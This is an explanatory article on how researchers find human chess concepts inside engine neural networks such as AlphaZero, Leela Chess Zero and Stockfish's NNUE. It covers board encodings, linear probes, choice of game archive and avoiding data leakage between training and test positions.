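# Extracting human-interpretable concepts from chess engine neural networks

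## What a chess network computes and what a concept is

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. For decades, programmers wrote an engine's knowledge by hand, giving it a number of points for a rook, for example, and a deduction for an exposed king. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind engine that replaced this handwritten knowledge with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, a champion program that used handwritten knowledge. Engines like AlphaZero play better than any human, but their knowledge is stored in millions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers therefore search the network's internal activity for patterns that match ideas chess players already have,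 such as king safety, or could learn.

A pattern found this way may not be a property of the network, because the researcher's choice of games, positions or board encoding can also affect the result.

### From position to move

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) shows a position in which White is about to make move 37. Most players would use a rook to capture on h5, written Rxh5. (The letters a to h name the columns from left to right, and the numbers 1 to 8 name the rows.) AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1.

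To get there, the engine first encodes the position as a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, which record where the pieces stand, where they stood in the seven preceding positions, and a few facts such as castling rights. These numbers pass through a chain of layers. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, count 20 layers, each of which outputs 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 in all. From the second layer on, each has the form

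zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹))

where zˡ is the output of layer l, gˡ is a correction that combines each square with its neighbours, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Since a layer adds to the previous output, much of what one layer holds survives into the next. Schut and colleagues number the layers differently: their layer 19 is the last one before the network splits, and their layers 20 to 24 lie beyond the split.

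After the split, the policy head gives a probability for each legal move, including Rxh5 and Qc1. The value head estimates the game's result as a single number from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), with 0 for a draw.

AlphaZero passes both outputs to a look-ahead procedure, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path of moves, preferring those with few visits, a high probability from the policy head and a high average value, until it reaches a new position for the network to evaluate. The resulting value counts towards the average of every move on the path. Suppose the policy head favoured Rxh5, as a human player would. Early simulations would mostly follow the capture, but if the positions beyond it kept being evaluated as level, later simulations would increasingly follow Qc1. In matches, AlphaZero plays the most visited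 move, even if the policy head gave another move a higher probability.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured what the search adds by running engines with and without it in one tournament and on 10,000 chess puzzles. Ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the game points.

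| Engine | What chooses the move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy head alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value head alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero (T82) | Policy head alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero (T82) | Value head alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero (T82) | Search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

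AlphaZero's policy head alone is almost 700 rating points weaker than the same network with search, so it matters which of the two a study examines. McGrath and colleagues deliberately left out the search because they wanted to study the "intuitive" part of the engine's play. Schut and colleagues included the search, reasoning that a plan only becomes visible over several moves. A study of the network alone may well find real chess knowledge, but in a weaker player than the one that beat Stockfish.

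### Training by self-play

AlphaZero's network starts with random numbers and plays random-looking chess. It then plays games against itself, with the search choosing the moves for both sides, and training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

(r − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value head's estimate v with the actual result r. The second compares the policy head's probabilities p with π, the share of search visits each move received. The last term keeps the parameters small. The improved network produces the next games, and the cycle repeats. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 training steps with 4,096 positions in each.

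The policy head therefore learns to reproduce the outcome of a search without running one, and some of what the search calculates ends up in the network. This gives researchers a reason to look in the network for more than simple rules of thumb.

AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules of chess, the board encoding and the training procedure, but no human games and no labels such as "good move" or "weak king". AlphaZero still learned on its own to play all twelve of the openings most popular with humans, and played them frequently. If researchers find a human concept in AlphaZero, the network cannot have copied it from human games. But the concept may have come from the researchers' test, since these tests usually rely on human definitions and often on human games.

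### The networks researchers have studied

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so outside researchers cannot repeat the studies of it. Most of them work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that rebuilt AlphaZero's method and publishes its networks. Leela's early networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's, and each layer combined information from a square and its neighbours. *2022 Progress!* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) reports the first change to this design, a policy head that uses attention, which lets any square draw information directly from any other. The developers then rebuilt the whole network as a transformer, a stack of attention layers like those in language models. *Transformer Progress* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the raw policy of one such network, BT4, is 270 Elo points stronger than that of the project's best convolutional network. *Chessformer*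 (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer design in full and reports that it adds over 100 Elo points to the strength of the complete engine.

BT4 is one of the two Leela transformers that matter most for the study of concepts. It has 15 layers with 1,024 numbers per square, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines its policy network. The title's "grandmaster-level" claim is based partly on a 5–0 score against one player rated above 2100, which is weak evidence because the grandmaster title requires 2500. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) is more informative, though hardly neutral, since it comes from Leela's developers. It reports that BT4's policy head solved more puzzles than DeepMind's best searchless network.

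T82 has 15 layers with 768 numbers per square. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in this network without any external search. Ruoss and colleagues list T82 as convolutional, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), which analyzes it layer by layer, describes a transformer with 24 attention heads per layer. The latter account is more trustworthy, so reading the table above as a comparison between convolution and attention would be misleading.

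Stockfish instead uses alpha-beta search, which examines far more positions than MCTS and discards branches that cannot affect the choice of move. In 2017 it searched 70 million positions a second, against AlphaZero's 80,000. Stockfish cannot use a large network at that speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small network, designed to update quickly after each move, for use alongside the handwritten evaluation. Version 16.1 removed the handwritten part. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* reports 10.5 million parameters in the input layer of the early network and only 17,500 in the three layers after it. The network estimates a position's value and has no policy head. Its training also differs from AlphaZero's. As Ruoss and colleagues point out, it learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, into which people had written their own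 chess concepts. Finding king safety in this network is therefore much less surprising than finding it in AlphaZero.

The same goes for the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained, which has 270 million parameters and plays without search. They used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, then trained the network to predict the resulting 15.3 billion values. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs.

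Maia is a family of networks that predict the move a human of a given rating would play, mistakes included. On a shared test set of human blitz games, Monroe and colleagues report that the original Maia predicted 51.6% of moves correctly, Maia-2 52.0% and Maia-3 57.1%. Maia-3 uses the same basic design as Leela's transformers but learned from human games instead of self-play. Comparing the two could help separate the effects of the design from those of the training games.

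### Concepts, activations and directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one position. In AlphaZero, this list has 16,384 numbers. A concept is a unit of chess knowledge that someone can recognise in positions and use to choose moves. Researchers have made this definition precise in different ways.

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A computer can apply such a function to any number of positions, but a person has to write it first, so the definition covers only what people already know how to describe. Schut and colleagues instead require that a concept help with a task and contain nothing irrelevant to it, but people don't need to have a name for it. They test a concept by training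 a second network on examples of it. If that network then chooses better moves in new positions, the concept carried usable knowledge.

They also distinguish static concepts, which are visible in a single position (such as the bishop pair), from dynamic concepts, which are visible only in a sequence of positions (such as a regrouping of pieces over several moves).

To connect a concept with activations, researchers usually look for a concept vector, a direction along which positions that show the concept score higher than positions that do not. Write z⁺ for the activation of any position with the concept, z⁻ for any position without it, and v_c for the vector. The condition is

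v_c · z⁺ ≥ v_c · z⁻

where the dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products. The sum is the position's concept score.

All this assumes that the network stores concepts as directions. Schut and colleagues call that a strong assumption, and defend it by pointing to the many concepts that linear methods have found in various kinds of networks. A more principled argument starts from the fact that a layer holds no information about the position that wasn't already in the input. A sufficiently powerful decoder could work out king safety from the bare board, so we would learn nothing about the network from its success on a layer's activations. But a weighted sum does very little computation, so if it can recover a concept from a late layer and not from the input, the layers in between probably computed that concept. The network's own layers are also built from weighted sums, so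 the next layer can immediately use information stored along a direction.

Looking for concepts as directions in a layer will miss some of them. In endgames where each side has one bishop, for example, players care whether the bishops move on squares of opposite colours, because endgames with opposite-coloured bishops are often drawn. Suppose, for illustration, that a layer held two relevant numbers: a is 1 if White's bishop is on light squares, b is 1 if Black's is, and otherwise they are 0. The bishops are on opposite colours when exactly one of the numbers is 1. A direction with weights w₁ and w₂ gives those positions the scores w₁ and w₂, and gives the same-colour positions the scores 0 and w₁ + w₂. For the opposite-colour positions to score at least as high as the same-colour ones, w₁ and w₂ must each be at least as large as both 0 and w₁ + w₂. This is possible only if both weights are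 zero, which gives every position the same score. The layer therefore has no useful vector for the concept, even though it contains all the information needed, but a later layer can have one if it computes the combination and stores it separately.

A failed search for a direction is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. A successful search also needs careful interpretation, since one vector can mix several ideas.

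### One move, several explanations

AlphaZero plays 37.Qc1 in a position that a grandmaster analysed for Schut and colleagues. The grandmaster chose Rxh5 and thought it was the only way for White to equalise. One explanation for AlphaZero's choice is the main line of its search, in which White moves a rook to e1 and a bishop to a4, advances a pawn to e5, captures on c6 with the bishop, and brings a knight to b3 on move 44, with the better position. This line is a faithful account of what the engine calculated, but it is of little help in the next game, where the pieces are on different squares.

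A second answer uses concepts that players already have. Schut and colleagues explain that White cannot break through on the right-hand side of the board, so the pieces regroup on the left, where they become more active. One could add that Black is vulnerable on c6, where White captures in both the main line and one of the sidelines. Any club player can follow this explanation, but it came after the move, and piece activity could equally have been a reason to play Rxh5, since White's pieces already look active on the right.

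The move may also reflect a concept nobody has named. Schut and colleagues print this position as a prototype, an example that scores high on a concept vector they found without human labels. The vector might represent "regroup when the attack has stalled", or something that only partly overlaps with those words. One position is not enough to decide among the three answers, and more than one could be correct.

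Extracting a concept takes several steps, and the researcher's choices at each step can affect the resulting concept. The board encoding comes first because it determines what the numbers in a layer can represent. Next, the researcher picks an archive of games, then the openings and individual positions to keep. The researcher can then test for concepts that people have already defined and search for others, either by comparing the lines an engine chose with those it rejected or by breaking activations into many small features. A direction found in the activations may not affect the choice of move, so the researcher has to alter the activations and check whether the output changes. Finally, people have to study examples of the concept and then find the right move in positions they have not seen.

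## How the board is encoded and what that does to concepts

Chess networks encode positions as numbers in several ways, and the encoding affects which labels a researcher can use for a concept and where in the network the concept appears. A position with four pieces illustrates the differences. White has a king on g1 and a queen on d4, and Black has a king on g8 and a knight on c6, which attacks the queen.

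### Grids

The 8 × 8 grids in AlphaZero's input are called planes. Twelve of them describe the pieces in one position: six for the side to move (pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king) and six for the opponent. If White is to move in the example, the plane for the mover's queens has a 1 on d4 and a 0 everywhere else. Two more planes count how often the position has occurred, since a third occurrence allows a draw. McGrath and colleagues give the size of the whole input as

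8 × 8 × (14h + 7)

where h is the number of positions in the stack. For AlphaZero h = 8, which gives the 119 planes. The last seven planes give the side to move, the four castling rights, the number of moves played, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Each of them repeats a single number on all 64 squares.

Leela's input has 112 planes. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) divides them into 13 for each of eight positions and eight for other facts about the game. According to Monroe and colleagues, six of those last eight encode the castling rights, the side to move and the time since the last capture or pawn move, while the other two are filled with zeros and ones respectively. These two constant planes are left over from convolutional networks, which used them to detect the edges of the board.

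Neither engine's list of planes includes en passant, a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after an enemy pawn has advanced two squares, so the network can recognise that the capture is available only by comparing the current position with the previous one. By McGrath and colleagues' own list, then, the current position does not quite capture the full state of the game, although they write that it does.

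A convolutional network keeps the grid layout from layer to layer, which affects the depth at which a concept appears. Each of AlphaZero's layers contains two 3 × 3 convolutions, and each convolution carries information only to adjacent squares. Information therefore travels at most two squares per layer, and a bishop on a1 needs about four layers to affect the numbers stored for h8. McGrath and colleagues point out that, as a result, early layers can reveal an attack on the queen only if the attacker is close to it. A concept may become easier to detect with depth partly because of the distance between the pieces.

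### Squares as tokens

Leela's transformers and Maia-3 use the Chessformer design. A transformer processes a list of items called tokens, and in Chessformer each token is one square. In the Leela version, the token for d4 holds the 112 numbers that the planes have at d4. The attention score that determines how much information square i receives from square j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + Bᵢⱼ

where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers computed from the two tokens. The second term, B, is Chessformer's own addition, the geometric attention bias. To produce it, the layer compresses the whole board into a short list of numbers, which it uses to mix a set of learned 64 × 64 templates. Monroe and colleagues give the example of a white rook on c1. The first term favours important pieces and B favours squares a rook's move away, so together they pick out a pinned knight on c5.

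Monroe and colleagues also compared the two terms in Maia-3, using 30,000 positions from human games. For a given square, the bias patterns in different positions had an average correlation of 0.770, compared with 0.230 for the first term. Between different squares in the same position, the average correlation was 0.005 for the bias and 0.816 for the first term. The bias therefore depends mostly on the square, and the first term mostly on the position. An attention pattern that looks like a chess concept may only reflect how a piece moves, so it helps to examine the terms separately.

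The policy head fits this layout because it scores each move by its start and destination squares, with an extra step for promotions. AlphaZero's layers also store their activations square by square, and Poupart displayed features of a convolutional Leela network on the board. Monroe and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they argue that their design lets researchers attribute activations to squares in a way that earlier designs do not naturally support. Their design's advantage over earlier ones is in its attention patterns, which show how much information passes between any two squares.

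After one attention layer, a square's token can hold information about any part of the board, so a feature that activates on d4 is not necessarily about d4. In Maia-3, however, features for forks and pins activated most strongly on the squares involved.

Maia-3's input differs from Leela's in two ways. It leaves out castling rights, so the network can only infer them from the pieces and the recent history. It also adds 256 numbers to every token to represent the two players' ratings. The same board can therefore produce different activations at beginner and master ratings, and the researcher has to choose which ratings to enter.

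### Text

DeepMind's searchless transformer reads positions in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a standard one-line description. With White to move, the example position is

6k1/8/2n5/8/3Q4/8/8/6K1 w - - 0 1

A FEN string lists the rows from 8 down to 1, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. It then gives the side to move, castling rights, any en passant square and two move counts. Monroe and colleagues count 77 tokens, 64 of them for the squares. FEN contains no earlier positions, so this network can represent a concept that depends on the previous move only if that concept can be inferred from the current board.

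A researcher must also choose which token's activation to read. The token for d4 is a natural place to look for an attack on the queen, but no token is an obvious place to look for "White has more space". A probe (a simple model trained to predict a concept from activations) may fail on one token even if another encodes the concept. Averaging over all tokens avoids the choice but dilutes information stored in a single square's token. Monroe and colleagues add that the network's position codes weaken attention between tokens that are far apart in the text. The corners a8 and h1 are at opposite ends of the board description, though a bishop can move between them in one turn.

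Chess language models receive only the moves of a game, not the board, so the network has to work out even a fact like "White's queen is on d4". In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar studied a model that splits each move into two tokens, so that a pawn's advance from e2 to e4 becomes "e2" and "e4". To give the model our four-piece position, a researcher has to enter a whole game that leads to it.

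With move text, the choice of token matters even more. After "e2" the move is unfinished and the model must predict a destination, while after "e4" the move is complete and it is the opponent's turn. Davis and Sukthankar averaged the attention patterns of the model's 144 attention heads over the openings of 1,000 games. Many heads behaved differently on start and destination tokens. Some attended to earlier destinations when predicting a destination and to earlier start squares when predicting a start square. If a researcher mixes the two kinds of token, a direction that seems to represent a concept may only separate the first half of a move from the second. Reading every position at the destination token avoids this.

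### Pairs of kings and pieces

Stockfish's first network had two sets of inputs, one for each king. Each set had an input for every combination of the king's square, another piece's type and that piece's square. There are ten types of other piece (five per colour), so each set had 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs. In the example, two inputs in each set are 1, for the queen and the knight, and the rest are 0. Most moves change only a few inputs, so the network is quick to update.

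This encoding makes facts about the king easy to find. "An enemy knight is close to my king" is a sum of inputs, so a linear probe could detect it before the network has computed anything. The meaning of "my" depends on where in the network the researcher looks. In the forum discussion *NNUE Question*, syzygy (2020) explains that the engine keeps a White half and a Black half, and takes account of the side to move only when it passes them to the next layer. Labels for White and Black therefore suit the values before that step, and labels for the mover and the opponent suit the values after it.

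### The view from the side to move

AlphaZero and Leela orient the board so that the side to move always plays up the board. lczerolens, a Python library for analysing Leela's networks, does this for Black by reversing the order of the rows, which turns c6 into c3 and d4 into d5. The table shows the result for the example and for the same position with the colours swapped, where Black's queen is on d5 and White's knight is on c3. The kings appear on g1 and g8 in every case.

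| Position | To move | What the input contains | "White's queen is attacked" | "My queen is attacked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | White | My queen d4, enemy knight c6 | Yes | Yes |
| Original | Black | My knight c3, enemy queen d5 | Yes | No |
| Colours swapped | White | My knight c3, enemy queen d5 | No | No |
| Colours swapped | Black | My queen d4, enemy knight c6 | No | Yes |

The first and last rows have the same input except for the plane that gives the side to move, but "White's queen is attacked" is true in one and false in the other. The middle rows conflict in the same way. If White is to move, an attack on the mover's queen makes the label true, and if Black is to move, an attack on the opponent's queen does. A linear probe therefore cannot compute the label from the attacks and the side to move, just as no set of weights worked for the opposite-coloured bishops. "My queen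 is attacked" does not have this problem. A researcher who tests only positions with White to move will not notice the difference, because the two labels then agree.

The searchless transformer, by contrast, reads FEN, which does not flip the board for the side to move. "White's queen is attacked" therefore keeps the same form whoever is to move, but to represent "my queen is attacked", the network must combine the attack with the side to move.

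Even labels defined relative to the side to move can be inconsistent if the encoding rotates the board. McGrath and colleagues write that AlphaZero's encoding flips Black's board both vertically and horizontally, which rotates it by 180 degrees. A black king that has castled short to g8 then appears on b1, while a white king that has castled short appears on g1. "My king has castled short" therefore corresponds to different squares for the two colours in AlphaZero, but to the same square in Leela. Stockfish's first network also rotated the board, which the Chess Programming Wiki calls strange for chess.

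Poupart observed a related problem in features learned without labels by contrastive sparse autoencoders, which compare good and bad continuations. Some features had a different "facet" for White and Black, which Poupart attributed to the flip. Because the side to move alternates, such a feature can seem active on one move and inactive on the next. Another feature activated mostly on a1, but also on a8 when the board was flipped for Black, probably because it was tied to the lower left corner of the input, which is a1 for White and a8 for Black. Poupart does not report how many features are affected, but suggests comparing only positions with the same side to move.

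### Missing history and constant inputs

Researchers often take positions from puzzles or databases without the preceding moves, so they have to fill in seven of the eight boards in Leela's input. Monroe and colleagues repeat the earliest available position, while lczerolens offers both this and a history of zeros. Neither matches the input from a normal middlegame, because a real history changes with every move and a blank one belongs at the start of a game. The network's activations may partly reflect this unfamiliar combination of position and history.

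Cooke (2018), in *How Leela uses history planes*, found while testing a rare opening that leaving out the move history can change which move an early Leela network plays. Without the history, the network with a 2,000-node search advanced a pawn to d5, which allowed Black to pin and win the queen. With the history filled in, it castled and avoided the pin. Omitting the history also changed the output of the policy head. This is one position and an old network, so it doesn't show how often history matters, but it does show that the effect can be large.

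In principle, earlier moves should hardly matter to a player who knows the current position and its castling and en passant rights. But a contributor to the forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0* argues that earlier moves can rule out continuations inconsistent with a correct plan already under way. McGrath and colleagues report that including history improves AlphaZero's performance only marginally. The gain is clearer for predicting human moves. In a small version of Maia-3, adding seven earlier positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly for weaker players, and extending the history to 31 positions gave no further gain. Monroe and colleagues suggest that the history provides information about the player. They also hid part of the history in 5% of training cases, so Maia-3 should cope better with isolated positions.

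Castling rights cause a different problem because they hardly vary in many samples. In a collection of late middlegames, almost every position may have all four set to zero, so the researcher cannot tell whether a concept depends on them. Standardising the inputs can make this worse by letting a few rare positions dominate the fit. If a right is available in 1% of positions, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so the positions that have it are about ten standard deviations above the mean. Castling rights do vary in a sample that covers whole games, but they disappear as the game goes on, so a probe for "opening position" may rely almost entirely on them.

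### Checks

One can test a Leela concept by swapping the colours of all the pieces, reversing the rows, and changing the history, castling rights and side to move to match. This alters only the side-to-move plane of the input, so any change in the concept score comes from that plane. For a FEN network, the same test alters almost the whole input, so a stable score is better evidence than it is for Leela that the network treats the two colours alike. If no castling rights remain, one can also reflect the board from left to right, because the rules are then the same on both sides. The reflection should barely change the score of a direction for forks, but it will change the score of one that merely responds to pieces on the right.

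A second check is to train the same probe on the raw input. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, did this for Stockfish 14.1, whose inputs also combine kings with pieces. Using 100,000 positions, they compared probes on the input with probes on the output of the first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to predict after that layer. The score for "winnable", Stockfish's handwritten adjustment for endgames that are hard to win, more than quadrupled, but the score for "space" barely rose. A probe on the hidden layer alone would not have shown that information about space was already in the input.

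The baseline also depends on the probe. McGrath and colleagues could predict each player's piece count from AlphaZero's raw input, but not the difference between the two counts, even though that difference is a weighted sum of the input. Their probes had a penalty that kept most weights at zero, so they could not use every square. Repeating the baseline without the penalty would be useful. So would repeating it on an untrained network, because each of AlphaZero's layers holds more than twice as many numbers as the input, and even a layer with random weights gives a probe more values to use.

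To test for dependence on history, one can reach the same position by different routes. The openings 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 and 1.c4 Nf6 2.d4 e6 lead to identical boards with the same player to move, but the intermediate positions differ. If z₁ and z₂ are the activations after the two routes, the change in the score for concept vector v_c is

Δ = |v_c · z₁ − v_c · z₂|

The researcher can repeat this with a blank history and a repeated one, then compare Δ with the usual gap between positions with and without the concept. If Δ is almost as large as that gap, the researcher needs complete games rather than isolated positions to study the concept.

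## Choosing the game archive

Researchers can take complete games from engine self-play, engine tournaments or collections of human play, and isolated positions from puzzle collections and test suites. They fit the concept vector only to the positions they choose, so if exposed kings appear mainly in lost positions, for instance, the vector for "exposed king" may partly represent losing.

### From game file to activations

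A game file usually contains the moves, the result, and the players' names and ratings. The moves are enough to rebuild every position with its history. Engine records can contain more. Leela's training records must include the position, the share of search visits each move received, and the result, because the training loss needs all three. In the forum thread *File format training data?* (anomander, 2018), Alexander Lyashuk explains that each training file is a gzip archive containing one fixed structure, repeated. The records in *stoofvlees data*, another set of engine training data, include a static evaluation of each position and an evaluation from a quiescence search, which follows captures until the position is quiet.

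Stored search statistics let a researcher compare chosen and rejected lines without running the search again. Stored evaluations require more care, because a Stockfish score attached to a human game is a useful label but not Leela's evaluation of the position.

To get from games to activations, a researcher has to:

1. Replay each game and save every position together with the seven before it.
2. Note the game, the move number and the side to move.
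3. Remove duplicates and any positions that do not suit the question.
4. Compute the concept label from the board.
5. Assign whole games to the training, validation and test sets.
6. Convert each position into the network's input, including any flip for Black.
7. Run the network once, without search, and save the output of the chosen layer.

Storage can limit the sample size before the supply of games does. At four bytes per number, the activations for 100,000 positions take up 6.6 GB for one AlphaZero layer and 131 GB for all 20. One BT4 layer needs four times as much storage as one AlphaZero layer because it has more numbers per square.

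Removing duplicates also means that the sample no longer reflects how often positions occur in play. The normal starting position, for example, occurs in almost every game but only once in a sample without duplicates. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing FEN strings, which merges positions that players reached by different routes, even though their activations may differ. FEN also includes move counts, so the same board on move 12 and on move 14 counts as two positions. Comparing only the pieces, side to move, castling rights and en passant square is a better way to remove repeated boards.

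*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses a version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned to need only the current board, not the game history, and reports that it performs as well as the original. Isolated positions are therefore safe to use with this version, although a concept found there may look different in the original.

### What the archives contain

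The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is a tournament for the strongest engines. Volunteers run the matches behind the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which cover engines of very different strengths. ChessBase sells a database of mostly tournament games, while Lichess offers the games played on its website for free. The Strategic Test Suite is a set of positions, each with a theme and recommended moves.

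| Archive | Size | Playing strength | Access | Over-represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero games | 1,308 games in one study | Above any human | Held by DeepMind | Positions from named human openings |
| Leela training games | 2.86 GB in one file alone | Above human level, with some random moves | Free, Open Database License | Unusual openings |
| TCEC | About 20,000 games in one study | Strongest engines | Free | Imposed openings |
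| CCRL | Over a million games | Weak to very strong engines | Free | Openings from shared books |
| ChessBase | Millions of games | Mostly tournament players | Commercial | Fashionable openings |
| Lichess games | Over 7.4 billion games | All levels, mostly amateurs | Free, no restrictions (CC0) | Blunders |
| Lichess puzzles | 5.68 million positions | Not applicable | Free | Tactics with one clear solution |
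| Strategic Test Suite | 1,500 positions | Not applicable | Free | Strategic themes |

The size of the Leela file comes from a copy that Rocketknight1 (2021) uploaded as *leela_training_data / 20210818.tar*. In *The importance of open data* (2021), Leela Chess Zero sets out the licence and welcomes Stockfish's use of the data. Lichess gives the number of puzzles and also lists 845 million evaluated positions. Lichess' *standard-chess-games* (2024) has the CC0 label.

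Access affects whether others can check a result. Anyone can download the Lichess games and publish the exact sample they used. A researcher who publishes a database derived from Leela's must keep it under the same licence, which is a small burden. A study based on ChessBase is harder to repeat, because other researchers need to buy the database and know which games the study used.

### Engine games

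After training, AlphaZero always plays the same moves on the same hardware, so repeated games from the normal starting position would be identical. Schut and colleagues therefore started their 1,308 games from positions in the Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings, a standard classification of human openings. In their test with a second network, they took the random comparison positions from AlphaZero's games rather than human games. They chose AlphaZero's games because it plays better than people and because its games are closer to its training data, so unfamiliar positions are less likely to distort the result.

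Even the closer archive differs from the games AlphaZero trained on. According to McGrath and colleagues, those training games include deliberate randomness. For the first 30 plies (a ply is a move by one player), the engine picks each move at random, with a higher probability for moves its search visited more often. It also adds noise to the policy head's probabilities. In 80% of the games, a side resigns once its expected score falls to 5% or below. The network therefore trained on many odd openings and relatively few hopeless positions. The games of Schut and colleagues instead begin with openings that people have named, so human choices shaped even this archive.

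For Leela, researchers can use the training games, but they need to match the files to the network they are studying. Older files contain games by earlier networks, which may have often played openings that the later one rarely plays.

Poupart used about 20,000 TCEC games to study Leela. He removed the opening moves the organisers had imposed and all positions before ply 20, then drew 200,000 random boards for training and 20,000 for testing. He reports getting 20 million boards from the games, but that cannot be right because it would mean 1,000 boards per game. Two million would be plausible. The error hardly affects his results, since he used only 220,000 of them.

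TCEC games are of high quality, but many come from alpha-beta engines, which may steer towards positions that Leela would avoid. CCRL adds weaker programs, so its games contain more mistakes. Those mistakes could help with a concept such as "undefended piece", which may be too rare in top engine games to provide enough examples.

### Human games

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from the full ChessBase archive. They wanted to follow concepts through AlphaZero's training, and a fixed set of human games kept the positions the same at every stage. With fresh self-play games, a probe's accuracy might have risen only because AlphaZero had started to reach different positions. This is a good reason to use a fixed archive, but not necessarily a human one. A fixed set of games by the finished AlphaZero would have served the same purpose and been closer to the network's late training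 data.

An archive of human games is useful for studying concepts such as the bishop pair. People developed these concepts to describe the positions they reach, so the archive contains plenty of examples. It is less suitable for finding concepts that people lack, because the relevant positions may never have occurred in human games.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* used rated Lichess games to learn features of BT4 without labels. It used 800 million square tokens (about 12.5 million full positions) for training and 100 million (about 1.6 million positions) for analysis. BT4 learned from self-play games, which contain far fewer amateur mistakes than this sample.

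The mismatch matters especially for features learned without labels. Training keeps a feature if it helps to reconstruct the activations in the sample, so common situations receive more features than rare ones. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes several features that concern immediate checkmates or threats to the queen. These features may be prominent in BT4's computation, or such situations may just be frequent on Lichess, where players often overlook them. Repeating the training on Leela's own games would help to distinguish the two explanations.

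There is still a case for the Lichess sample. During a search, the engine has to evaluate positions that follow bad moves as well as good ones, and human games contain many positions that follow bad moves. A sample that includes mistakes may therefore resemble some of the positions the network evaluates during search better than self-play games do, even though self-play games are closer to its training.

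A researcher can also reduce the number of mistakes by choosing games with a higher standard of play. *Introducing the Lichess Elite Database* describes a selection of games between players rated at least 2400 and opponents rated at least 2200, excluding very fast "bullet" games. The openings in these games are still those that strong humans prefer.

### Puzzles and test suites

Lichess made its puzzles by searching 600 million analysed games and re-analysing interesting positions. Lichess' *chess puzzles*, an earlier description of the collection, explains that Stockfish did the re-analysis and a program then added tags. Each attempt counts as a rated game between the user and the puzzle, which determines the puzzle's difficulty rating, and users' votes refine the tags. The tags are convenient concept labels, but a probe trained on them partly learns the tagging program's definition of a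 fork or a pin.

Nearly every puzzle contains a strong move that the solver has to find, so a probe needs ordinary positions for contrast to learn to recognise the presence of a tactic. If the positive examples come from puzzles and the negative ones from normal games, the probe may learn other differences, such as the material balance or missing move history. In the puzzle files, the first move listed belongs to the opponent, and the solution begins with the second. A researcher who doesn't play the first move before running the network will get activations for the wrong side.

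The Strategic Test Suite has 100 positions for each of 15 themes, including knight outposts and open files. Schut and colleagues left out one theme because its data had an irregular format. The suite covers slow plans that puzzle collections tend to miss, but it is small. Training on 80% of the positions leaves 20 per theme for testing.

Schut and colleagues also made some positions by hand. For a concept such as "there is a queen on the board", they took 100 grandmaster positions with the piece and removed it to create 100 without it. This controls for everything else on the board, but removing one side's queen usually leaves that side in a losing position. The resulting vector could represent the queen, the change in material or the change in who is winning, and perfect accuracy on similar pairs would not show which. Adding pairs in which both sides lose a queen would be useful.

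### Positions from the same game

Most moves change only two squares, so neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical. Their inputs overlap even more, since seven of the eight boards in one input also appear in the next, although shifted and seen from the other side. Many labels also last for many moves. If White has the bishop pair on move 15, White will probably still have it on move 16.

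If a researcher divides positions at random between training and testing, positions from the same game will end up in both sets. With 1,000 games of 80 positions each and 80% of all positions in training, about 96% of test positions from the middle of a game will have the position immediately before or after them in the training set. A probe with 16,384 weights can learn to recognise one game's pawn structure and attach the right label to it. It will then score well on the test without having learned anything that applies to a new game.

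Keeping each game entirely in either the training set or the test set prevents this. The researcher should also keep together any games that share a long opening, and any search lines that start from the same position. Some of Poupart's features illustrate the danger. They activated on almost every square along one line of moves but not along another, and he describes them as lookup tables. He does not mention dividing the data by game. If he drew the training and test boards at random from the same games, each test board had about ten training boards from its own game.

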